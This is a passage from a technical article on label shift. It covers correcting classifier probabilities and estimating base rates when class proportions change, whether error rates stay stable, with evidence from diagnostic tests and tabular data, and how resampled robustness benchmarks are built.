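An analyst who knows the new base rate could also retrain the model on data resampled to match it. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, compared retraining with correcting the existing model's predictions, using image collections with 100 to 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies on test sets with the new class mix:

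| Dataset and change in class mix | Original model | Retrained | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, unequal to equal | 31.7% | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-100, equal to unequal | 63.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Places365, unequal to equal | 25.1% | 25.0% | 33.0% |
| ImageNet, unequal to equal | 34.3% | 30.0% | 37.3% |

The comparison includes only one retraining run per dataset, but the differences are large, and correction takes almost no computation. Retraining with balanced classes may have done so badly because the model overfit the repeated images of rare classes.

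The correction also requires the old base rate. Sipka and colleagues usually got better results when they estimated it by averaging the model's predictions on its training data than by counting the training labels. On Places365, counting labels gave 28.0% accuracy, compared with 33.0% in the table. This makes sense if the network's average predictions don't fully match the class mix it was trained on, because the correction has to remove the base rate implicit in those predictions.

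EchoNext-Mini uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's probability of having each of 11 heart conditions and of having at least one of them. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran it on its own benchmark and on 45,878 patients from another hospital. At the hospital, its average prediction for each of the 11 conditions was between 28% and 42%, although the conditions affected between 0.6% and 22.4% of patients. The benchmark showed the same pattern, so the change of hospital did not cause it. Training on balanced classes or with class weights would produce such predictions.

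Otabor and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of each condition by the odds of its base rate in the model's training data, which is the odds formula for a model trained on equal classes. On the benchmark, this reduced the average gap between mean prediction and observed rate from 0.251 to 0.014. At the hospital the results were more mixed:

| Condition | Observed rate | Average prediction, as released | Average prediction, corrected |
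|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aortic stenosis (narrowed valve) | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% |
| Mitral regurgitation (leaking valve) | 8.8% | 37.4% | 7.9% |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% |

The correction multiplied predictions by a constant based on the training data's base rates rather than the hospital's, and it did worst where the two differed most. Platt scaling on the hospital's labels brought all the average predictions close to the observed rates. It also corrected the calibration slope, which a constant multiplier can't do. For one leaking-valve condition, the slope was 0.56 both before and after the multiplication, and 0.99 after Platt scaling.

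Developers can also publish a model with separate intercepts for several base rates. *Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk* describes a model for patients with cirrhosis, trained on data that were half cases by design. The developers calculated intercepts for base rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, shifting each until the average prediction equalled the target rate. The method is sound if the patients in the average are weighted to match the target rate. For the two-score detector at a base rate of 10%, the correct predictions average 0.167 over a balanced sample, so lowering that average to 0.10 would overcorrect.

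Evidence on such corrections in medicine is mixed. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* recommends one for estimating the risk of a rare inherited form of diabetes when the only training data come from a case-control study, but it also cites an earlier comparison in which the same correction performed worst. The paper suggests that the results may differ because the method assumes that patients' characteristics have the same distribution in the training data and the target population. In the paper's own tests, the method performed poorly when this assumption did not hold.

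The same kind of weighting can correct prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The sets then contained the true class less often than intended. Weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its class's new share to its old one restored the intended rate. On real wine-quality data, this worked well with the true ratios and slightly less well with estimated ones.

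### Estimating the base rate from the flags

The new base rate is often unknown. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) separates three tasks: detecting that the class mix has changed, estimating the new mix, and correcting the predictions. Estimating the new mix requires no new labels if the classifier's error rates on each class have stayed the same.

The share of cases that a detector flags is π′·TPR + (1 − π′)·FPR. Solving for the base rate gives

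$$\pi' = \frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the bank's detector flags 12% of payments in one month. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated base rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%, compared with 12% from counting the flags alone.

Moreo traces this method to Forman, who called it adjusted classify and count, and notes that Lipton and colleagues (2018) popularised it in machine learning as black box shift estimation. With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces the two rates. It records how often the classifier assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class, and the analyst inverts it to solve for the class shares. The method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

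The estimate is very sensitive to the error rates, however. If the bank's FPR is really 0.08, the same 12% flag rate implies a base rate of 4.9%. Near these values, an error of one percentage point in the FPR moves the estimate by about one point in the opposite direction. That hardly matters if a third of the cases are positive, but if 1% of payments are fraudulent and the FPR has risen from 0.05 to 0.06, the formula with the old FPR gives 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

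The estimated base rate also has sampling error. With 1,000 payments and a flag rate of 12%, its 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, not counting uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. The margin is wider for weak detectors because the formula divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is smaller for them.

The estimate can be negative. If the bank's detector flags only 4% of payments, the formula gives −1.2%. Sipka and colleagues found that negative estimates are common when there are many classes, and that using them can be worse than making no correction. On ImageNet, correcting with the inverted matrix lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%. Their remedy is to consider only class shares that are non-negative and sum to 1, and choose the ones that make the observed decisions most likely. A version that averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions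 raised accuracy to 35.9%.

An unexpected flag rate can also arise for reasons unrelated to the base rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an AI system that researchers ran at two screening services after setting its thresholds on historical data. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. The researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The paper doesn't isolate a cause, but a higher cancer rate is unlikely to be the explanation, because if 1% of screened women have cancer, doubling that rate would add at most one percentage point to the flag rate.

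Some correction methods assume instead that the base rate stays roughly constant. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents one that attributes changes in the scores to how clinics acquire their images. Its developers consider the assumption reasonable for screening programmes with similar populations, but warn against using the method when the cause of a shift is unclear.

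The bank's 12% flag rate is consistent with both assumptions. It could mean that 8.2% of payments are fraudulent and the FPR is still 0.05, or that 1% are fraudulent and the FPR has risen to 0.112. These explanations call for opposite responses, so the bank would have to check some of the flagged payments to find out which is correct. About 62% of flagged payments would be fraudulent in the first case and 7.5% in the second, so checking a few dozen would be enough.

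### Estimating the base rate from the scores

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a method that uses the scores, not just the flags. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM). The analyst starts with the old base rate as the estimate, corrects every prediction to that estimate with the odds formula, and takes the average corrected prediction as the next estimate. The analyst repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

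For the two-score detector in the 10% population, 26% of cases score 0.8 and 74% score 0.2. The average score, 0.356, is the first new estimate of the base rate. Correcting the original scores to that base rate gives 0.689 and 0.121, which average 0.269. The next estimates are 0.217 and 0.185, and they continue down to 0.10. At 0.10, the corrected scores are 0.308 and 0.027, which average 0.10, so the estimate stops changing.

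EM finds the base rate under which the observed scores are most likely, but only if the original scores were calibrated. Suppose the detector is overconfident and outputs 0.95 and 0.05 for the same cases. EM then estimates a base rate of 23%, because scores this extreme imply an FPR of 0.05, but the actual FPR is 0.20. Inverting the confusion matrix would still give 10%.

Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so a natural remedy is to first calibrate them on labelled data from the old population. Sipka and colleagues report that Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) found temperature scaling unsuitable for this, possibly because it leaves large systematic biases between classes. Alexandari and colleagues added a constant for each class, after which EM outperformed the confusion-matrix methods.

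Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, tested this again and added a method of their own, LEIP. It begins by counting the predicted classes of the most confident cases. It then goes through the other cases from most to least confident, correcting each to the class mix counted so far and adding its most probable class to the count. A last pass corrects all the cases with the final mix. These are the errors for strongly shifted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 2,500 images for calibration. Each figure is 1,000 times the mean squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old class shares:

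| Calibration beforehand | Confusion matrix, stabilised | EM | LEIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with a constant per class | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Separate scale and constant per class | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

All the methods did far better than counting the predicted classes without adjustment, which gave an error of 50.1. Calibration matters more than the choice between EM and LEIP. Without calibration, or with temperature scaling alone, the confusion matrix is the safer choice.

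However, calibration with class constants can lower accuracy. When Sipka and colleagues applied it to a network trained on an imbalanced version of ImageNet and then used EM, accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 34.6% for EM alone and 34.3% with no correction. They suspect that the constants overfit to errors in the validation data, which is a risk with hundreds of classes and few examples of each.

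Most of these experiments subsample the test data, but Sipka and colleagues also tried two tasks in which the training and test images came from different collections. EM raised the accuracy of a classifier covering 10,000 plant species from 38.0% to 41.4% on a test set of only 2,072 images. It raised the accuracy of a network trained on web photographs and tested on ImageNet from 57.1% to 58.2%. In one subsampled test, EM raised accuracy from 58% to 83%. The gains aren't directly comparable because the class mix changed by different amounts in these tests, but the large one is a poor guide to what a user should expect. Sipka and colleagues advise against estimating the class mix from an extremely small sample.

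Godau and colleagues' original workflow took the deployment base rate from medical records, epidemiology or an estimate of this kind. The extended study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), again covers 30 medical tasks and reports that base rates can be estimated accurately and reliably from the data.

### Checking calibration without labels

The same reasoning lets us estimate calibration error in a population without labels. In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) sort cases into bins by score, as for ordinary ECE. For each bin, they take the share of all labelled old cases that are positive and fall into that bin, and multiply it by the ratio of the new base rate to the old. This estimates the share of all new cases that are positive and fall into the bin. They divide it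 by the share of new cases in the bin to get the expected frequency of positives there, which they compare with the predictions.

In the two-score example, 40% of the old balanced cases were positives that scored 0.8. The base rate has fallen to a fifth of its old value, so 8% of the new cases should be positives with that score. Since 26% of the new cases score 0.8, the expected frequency of positives among them is 8/26, or 0.308, which matches the true value.

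Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, then used this estimate to recalibrate models, choosing the temperature that minimises it. They compared the result with other methods on test sets subsampled to equal classes. The table gives the calibration error, summed over the classes, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four models:

| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on old data | EM with class constants | LaSCal |
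|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal's large lead over the other methods on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, and suspect that the optimisation process was the cause. A very high temperature makes the predicted probabilities nearly equal across classes. On a test set with 100 equally common classes, predicting 1% for each class on every example would give no calibration error by this measure, but the predictions would be useless for telling the classes apart. On the other datasets, LaSCal performs about as well as the best alternative.

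LaSCal also has the same limits as temperature scaling. In the two-score example, no temperature reduces the ECE at a 10% base rate below about 0.17, while the odds formula reduces it to zero. LaSCal's estimate of calibration error seems more valuable than its recalibration method. On lymph node images, the estimate stayed close to the true error as the ratio of negatives to positives moved from 5:1 to 1:4. It needs a few thousand cases, and with only 1,000 it tended to be too high.

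Moreo proved that a perfect method for recalibrating a two-class model, estimating the base rate or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. If predictions are calibrated for the new population, their average is its base rate. Conversely, applying a perfect base-rate estimator to each group of cases with the same score would give the calibrated probability for that score.

The equivalence means that any method that predicts a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data also solves the seemingly harder problem of recalibrating it. All three tasks depend on assumptions about what has changed. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* likewise notes that predictions from medical models generally can't be corrected without assumptions about the specific nature of the shift.

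### Why precision at a fixed recall stays the same

Correcting for the base rate doesn't change how a detector ranks cases. If the bank wants to catch 90% of frauds, the correction changes the threshold it needs, but the same payments are flagged and precision is still 15%. Raising precision at that recall requires a lower false positive rate, and therefore a better ranking.

If the bank keeps the same numerical threshold, the correction only trades precision against recall, as moving the threshold on the uncorrected scores would.

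Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used their estimates to correct the classifier. In their most extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell by a significant margin. They conclude that current methods of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective and call for more robust ones. But even a perfect correction can have the same effect, as in the two-score example, where accuracy rises and recall falls to zero. Choosing the most probable class minimises the number of errors, and when a class is very rare this can mean almost never choosing it. Someone who cares about the rare classes should keep the corrected probabilities and weight misses of those classes more heavily when choosing a class.

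With three or more classes, the correction can change which cases rank highest for a given class. Suppose one payment has a 40% chance of being fraud and a 60% chance of being a gift, while another is equally likely to be fraud or a bill. If gifts become ten times rarer relative to frauds and bills, the first payment's chance of being fraud rises to 87% and the second's stays at 50%. The first payment now ranks higher, so precision at a fixed recall can improve. A detector that outputs only a probability of fraud can't benefit from this, because its score doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between gifts and bills.

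## Whether error rates stay constant when base rates change

Converting precision to a new base rate, correcting probabilities with the odds formula and estimating a base rate from the flags all assume that the classifier's TPR and FPR stay the same. Random resampling keeps them constant on average, but a real change in the base rate may alter them.

Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. In a hospital's test set, 80% of the ill patients have severe cases, so the TPR is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If the hospital deletes healthy patients to raise the base rate, the TPR stays at exactly 0.88. If it deletes ill patients at random to lower the base rate, the TPR is still 0.88 on average, though it can easily be off by five points if only 50 ill patients remain. But in a screening population, only 20% of the ill people may have severe cases, which would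 make the TPR 0.67.

If the programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, and the FPR is 0.05 in both places, the results are:

| | Forecast from the hospital test set | Actual result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ill people detected | 880 | 670 |
| Ill people missed | 120 | 330 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 15.1% | 11.9% |

Precision is only a little lower than forecast, but the programme misses nearly three times as many ill people. Estimating the base rate from the flags would give 0.75% instead of 1%. Resampling the hospital's data to a base rate of 1% would not have revealed any of this, because four in five of the remaining ill patients would still be severe cases.

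### Webb and Ting's objection

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against assuming that a classifier's ROC curve will stay the same when the class mix changes. Machine learning researchers had promoted ROC curves partly because such changes were not supposed to affect them. Webb and Ting argued that this expectation is unreasonable when a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies can change at different rates, like the severe and mild cases above, or when the class depends causally on some of the inputs.

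Their example of causal dependence is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose each condition holds on half of all days, independently of the other, so the golfer plays on 25% of days. A classifier that uses only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. It never misses a game, but it wrongly predicts golf on a third of the days without one.

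Now suppose the golfer starts to play on 40% of days. The classifier's FPR depends on the reason:

| | Days with golf | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Originally | 25% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pleasant weather rises from 50% to 80% of days | 40% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Free days rise from 50% to 80% of days | 40% | 1 | 0.17 |

The same change in the base rate can double the FPR or halve it. An analyst who resampled the original days until 40% had golf would get an FPR of 0.33, which is wrong in both cases.

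### Fawcett and Flach's reply

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted the golf example but argued that it represents only one type of problem. They wrote X → Y for problems in which the inputs influence the class, as weather influences golf, and Y → X for problems in which the class influences the inputs. In a Y → X problem, positives and negatives come from two separate populations, and the base rate changes when one supplies more cases than before. Such a change has much the same effect as resampling at random within each class.

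A classifier's true positive and false positive rates should stay the same in an epidemic, when more people are infected but the symptoms don't change unless the organism mutates. The rates should also stay the same in a factory that coats fluorescent tubes using a heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they more often fail to get hot enough, so more tubes are badly coated, but a bad coating looks the same as before.

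They conceded that Y → X problems can still have subclasses. In mobile phone fraud, the legitimate users include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and there may be several types of fraudster too. If one type grows faster than the others, the TPR and FPR can change even though every type behaves as before.

This is a large concession because most classes that people want to detect contain subclasses. An epidemic may begin among schoolchildren and spread to the elderly, whose symptoms differ. Worry about the epidemic may also lead more people with ordinary colds to see a doctor, which changes the mix of negatives. Classifying a problem as Y → X answers one of Webb and Ting's two objections, but the other still applies unless the mix of subclasses is stable.

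Subclasses of negatives matter most when a detector must have a very low FPR. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary negatives but half of a new type. If the new type makes up 1% of negatives, the FPR rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. With a TPR of 0.90 and a base rate of 1%, precision falls from 90% to 60%. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) examines a method that selects promising molecules by comparing their scores with those of known failures. It proves that, in the worst case, a tiny share of unfamiliar failures in a large pool can make nearly all of the selected molecules failures.

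Fawcett and Flach said it was impossible to tell which type of problem is more common. They asked critics of the assumption to show how often it fails in practice, how much harm this does, and what people should do instead.

### What causal direction implies for probabilities

A case's odds are its likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds, so changing the base rate must change at least one of the odds and the likelihood ratio for given inputs. If the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms, a stable likelihood ratio is natural to expect, which is label shift. If the inputs cause the outcome, stable odds are more natural to expect, which is covariate shift.

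The two kinds of shift have opposite effects on a classifier. Take the detector that scores every case 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated when half the cases are positive. The base rate can fall to 30% because positives become rarer (label shift), or because fewer cases have inputs that score 0.8 (covariate shift):

| | Original, 50% positive | Label shift to 30% | Covariate shift to 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
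| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of positives among cases scoring 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Share of positives among cases scoring 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Label shift preserves the error rates but disrupts calibration, while covariate shift changes the error rates and leaves calibration intact. Applying the odds formula after covariate shift would therefore lower a correct probability of 0.80 to 0.63.

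Real changes can also fall between the two. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) describes a disease that affects 20% of people aged 40 or under and 40% of older people in one population, but 10% and 50% in another. If the two age groups are equally large, 30% of people are ill in both populations, so monitoring only the overall base rate would show no change. But the share of ill people who are over 40 rises from 67% to 83%. The TPR of a detector that finds 90% of the older patients and 60% of the younger ones would therefore rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

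Their solution is to assume label shift only within each age group. The odds formula then needs a separate multiplier for each group, here 1.5 for older people and 0.44 for younger ones. A version of the expectation-maximisation method can estimate the new rates without labels. On synthetic data and a database of hospital patients, this approach gave higher balanced accuracy than methods that assume ordinary label shift, especially when the overall base rate had not changed. The analyst must still know which variable matters and have it in the data.

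Choi notes that label shift can hold for a finer outcome but fail when an analyst groups the outcome into two classes. With three classes (healthy, mild and severe), the hospital and the screening programme differ by a pure label shift, since mild cases look the same in both places and so do severe ones. Once the analyst merges mild and severe into "ill", the ill people in the two places look different because the mix of mild and severe cases differs.

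### Evidence from diagnostic tests

Medicine has the most evidence on how often error rates change, because researchers have evaluated many tests repeatedly in places with different base rates. One large set of evidence is 6,909 studies in 552 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews. In the quarter of studies with the highest base rates, the odds of detecting an ill patient are 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy patient are 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. The two middle quarters fall between them on both measures.

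For a test with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in the bottom quarter, these ratios imply a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.19 in the top quarter. Suppose someone measures the test's rates where the disease is common and then uses the test where 2% of people are ill. With the rates from the first place, the precision formula predicts that 8% of positive results will be right. With the rates that apply in the second place, it predicts 14%. In this case, using the first place's rates underestimates precision and slightly overestimates the share of ill people the test will find.

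Results were less consistent in an earlier set of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. The base rate was significantly associated with the TPR, the FPR or both in eight of them. In all eight, the FPR was higher where the disease was more common, but the TPR had no overall association with the base rate. Some differences were very large. For CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, the estimated TPR rose from 0.69 to 0.98 and the FPR from 0.03 to 0.42 as the base rate went from 25% to 82%.

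Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, compared patients seeking help for the first time with patients whom another doctor had referred to a specialist. The usual expectation is that both the TPR and the FPR are higher after referral. None of the 13 tests they examined fitted it:

| Among patients not yet referred | Tests |
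|---|---:|
| Higher TPR, higher FPR | 7 |
| Higher TPR, lower FPR | 2 |
| Lower TPR, higher FPR | 4 |

The TPR of a violent cough as a sign of whooping cough was 0.30 higher before referral than after it, while the TPR of ultrasound for inflamed sinuses was 0.22 lower. Rapid tests for streptococcal throat infections performed about equally well in both settings. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, since some are based on only a few studies. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate, because several of the conditions were more common before referral. Still, it suggests that no general correction exists for moving a test from one setting to another.

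### Why accuracy varies with the base rate

The usual explanation is the spectrum effect, in which a test performs differently in groups whose disease is more or less advanced. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that many diseases are defined by cut-offs on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for example, can be defined as a fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. Measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off, so the error rates depend on how many people are near it.

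One simulation moved a whole population up or down the scale. As the disease became more common, the TPR and FPR both rose, by up to about 30 percentage points. Another simulation used a population made up of two groups, one mostly well above the cut-off and the other mostly well below it. With 20% of people ill, the TPR was 0.98 and the FPR 0.01 in this population, compared with 0.85 and 0.05 in the first. Error rates can therefore differ between populations with the same base rate.

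The second population resembles the sample in a study that takes its patients from a hospital clinic and its healthy subjects from elsewhere. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who reads that a new test for bacterial infection has a TPR and specificity of 97% in such a study. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, the precision formula gives 78%. In a study of the general population, the test has a TPR of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a precision of 50%. The first figure is too high, even though it uses the right base rate, because the first study left out the difficult cases.

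Referral can change the error rates even when severity plays no part. Suppose 10% of a family doctor's patients have a disease, and a symptom is present in 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The doctor refers everyone with the symptom and a tenth of the others. Among the referred patients, the base rate is 25%, and the symptom has a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.71. Both rates rose because the doctor used the symptom to select patients, not because it became more closely linked to the disease. The same problem arises when an older filter selects the payments that reach a fraud detector.

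Errors in the reference standard, the method that decides who is really ill, can produce a similar pattern. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The reference standard misses 10% of ill people and wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as ill, and its errors are unrelated to the test's. If half the people are ill, the test appears to have a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.18. If 5% are ill, it appears to have a TPR of 0.49 and an FPR of 0.10. The apparent TPR falls because, at the lower base rate, about half of the people labelled ill are actually healthy. A machine learning benchmark with a few wrong labels has the same problem when positives are rare.

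Doctors may also be more likely to read an ambiguous scan or symptom as positive when they expect the disease. Lowering their threshold in this way raises both their true positive rate and their false positive rate. A classifier with a fixed threshold can't do this, which is a reason to expect its error rates to be somewhat more stable than a doctor's.

All four explanations can make the TPR and FPR rise together with the base rate, so the pattern in the 6,909 studies can't distinguish between them. The studies also tested different patients, often at different hospitals, so the association doesn't show that the base rate caused the differences in error rates. Vijfschagt and colleagues note that testing the same patients before and after referral would be more informative, but they found no studies that did so. The evidence shows that error rates often differ between places with different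 base rates, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a particular classifier's rates will change.

### Evidence from tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues studied real differences between places and years in five tabular datasets, covering income, house moves and public health insurance in the US census, the severity of road accidents, and the length of taxi rides. Their benchmark, WhyShift, splits each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the inputs, p(x), and a part due to changes in how the label depends on them, p(y|x). The method compares the two populations on inputs that are common in both, so any remaining gap must come from p(y|x).

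Liu and colleagues found that changes in p(y|x) were the main cause of the loss in most of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. They report the share as 80% in one place and 87% in another. Because these pairs all had a large loss, the share among all changes could be different. They expect changes in p(y|x) to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to determine the label.

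This result doesn't show how often the label-shift assumption fails, because label shift itself changes p(y|x). WhyShift would therefore count at least part of a pure label shift as a change in p(y|x).

In a more informative case study by Liu and colleagues, a model that predicted whether people in California earned at least $50,000 lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They suspected that language was involved and added a variable for English proficiency, which reduced the loss to about 2 points. This fits an X → Y problem in which a missing input affects income and differs between the two places. Resampling Californians to match Puerto Rico's share of high earners would not have reproduced the problem. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota instead.

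When researchers created a shift artificially by resampling people by age, models' accuracies in the original population explained 84% of the variation in their accuracies in the new one. In six natural shifts, the figure ranged from 4% to 75%, and it tended to be low where changes in p(y|x) dominated. The artificial shift changed the mix of ages, not of classes, but the results give a reason to doubt that a ranking of models on resampled data will hold after a natural change.

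### Testing the label-shift assumption

An analyst with labelled cases from both populations can test directly whether p(x|y) has changed. Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, do this with a method called DetectShift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only if they are identical. The total difference between the populations splits into two parts:

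$$\text{KL}_{x,y} = \text{KL}_{x|y} + \text{KL}_{y}$$

The last term comes from the class proportions alone. Under label shift it accounts for the whole difference, and KL<sub>x|y</sub> is zero.

To estimate the total, the analyst pools the cases and trains a classifier to predict which population each one came from, using its inputs and its label. Subtracting the part due to the class proportions leaves an estimate of KL<sub>x|y</sub>. The analyst then shuffles the population tags at random within each class and recalculates the estimate, repeating this many times. If the original estimate is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the cases within at least one class probably differ between the populations. Shuffling keeps the rate of false alarms at the chosen level, however good the classifier is.

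A bank or hospital that cares about only one detector can more simply compare its TPR and FPR on the old and new labelled cases, but finding enough positives is difficult. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the TPR has fallen from 0.88 to 0.67, a hospital needs about 25 new positives, assuming that it knows the old rate precisely. At a base rate of 1%, that means determining the true status of about 2,500 randomly chosen people. Noticing a fall to 0.83 would take about 36,000 people. The hospital can't save effort by checking only the people the test flags, because the cases the test misses lower the TPR.

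Checking whether the base rate has changed is easier than checking whether p(x|y) has stayed the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends comparing the proportions of true labels before and after deployment, and notes that this takes fewer labels than detecting a change in p(y|x). A significant difference shows that the base rate has changed, but not that p(x|y) has stayed the same.

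Without new labels, the interpretation depends even more on assumptions. Lipton and colleagues proposed testing whether the distribution of a classifier's predictions has changed. Under label shift, such a change means that the base rate has changed. But they found that covariate shift and concept shift can also trigger the test, so a positive result doesn't identify the cause. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that if p(x|y) is fixed, a deviation from the expected data must come from a change in the base rate, and if p(x) is fixed, it must come from a change in p(y|x).

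Unlabelled scores can sometimes rule out label shift. Suppose a detector gives 60% of positives a high score, 30% a medium score and 10% a low score, while the figures for negatives are 5%, 15% and 80%. If 16% of new cases score high, label shift implies a base rate of 20%, and 18% of cases should then have a medium score. If 30% do, and there are enough cases to exclude chance, no base rate fits both figures, so something other than the base rate must have changed. Passing this check is weaker evidence, because other changes can produce the same proportions. The check doesn't work for a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, because any flag rate between its FPR and its TPR fits some base rate.

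## Robustness benchmarks made by resampling classes

A robustness benchmark measures how a classifier's performance changes when the test data differ from the training data. Collecting new data is expensive, so many researchers instead change the class proportions of a dataset they already have. Such tests are useful for methods that adapt to the data they classify, but they add almost no information to the original test results for an ordinary classifier, which scores each case independently of the others.

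### How researchers build the tests

To build these benchmarks, researchers usually sort labelled test examples by class, choose new class proportions, and draw examples at random from each class to match those proportions. Researchers differ mainly in how they choose them.

Some protocols change the share of a single class. In Lipton and colleagues' tweak-one shift, one class receives a chosen share and the others divide the rest equally. With ten classes, if one has a share of 70%, each of the others has 3.3%. In their knock-out shift, the researcher deletes part of one class from the training and validation data and leaves the test data unchanged. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), which proposes a way of combining several models, finds the class on which the models are least accurate and increases its share of the test set step by step, until the test set contains only that class.

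Other protocols draw all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, describe a simple procedure: draw a random number for each class from a gamma distribution, then divide each number by their total. A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Zhang and colleagues print one example for each of several values, with ten classes:

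| α | Largest class | Smallest class | Classes below 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.0% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 3.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 5.8% | 0 |

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) multiplies α by each class's original share, so with ten equal classes, its α of 10 corresponds to an α of 1 in this table.

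The researcher must also decide whether to draw examples with replacement. Lipton and colleagues draw with replacement, which keeps the test set large but repeats examples. Without replacement, the class whose share grows by the largest factor limits the size of the test set. ImageNet's validation data, for example, contain 50 images of each of 1,000 classes, so a mix that gives one class 20% can have at most 250 images. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that severe shifts left fewer than 50 images and gave noisy results, so it uses a milder shift that leaves about 300. Even with 300 images, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

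Researchers who develop base-rate estimators test them with the artificial-prevalence protocol, which draws test samples at every base rate on a grid, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trace the protocol to a 2005 paper by Forman, who also varied the training base rate in the same way. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) draws ten test sets at each of 101 evenly spaced base rates.

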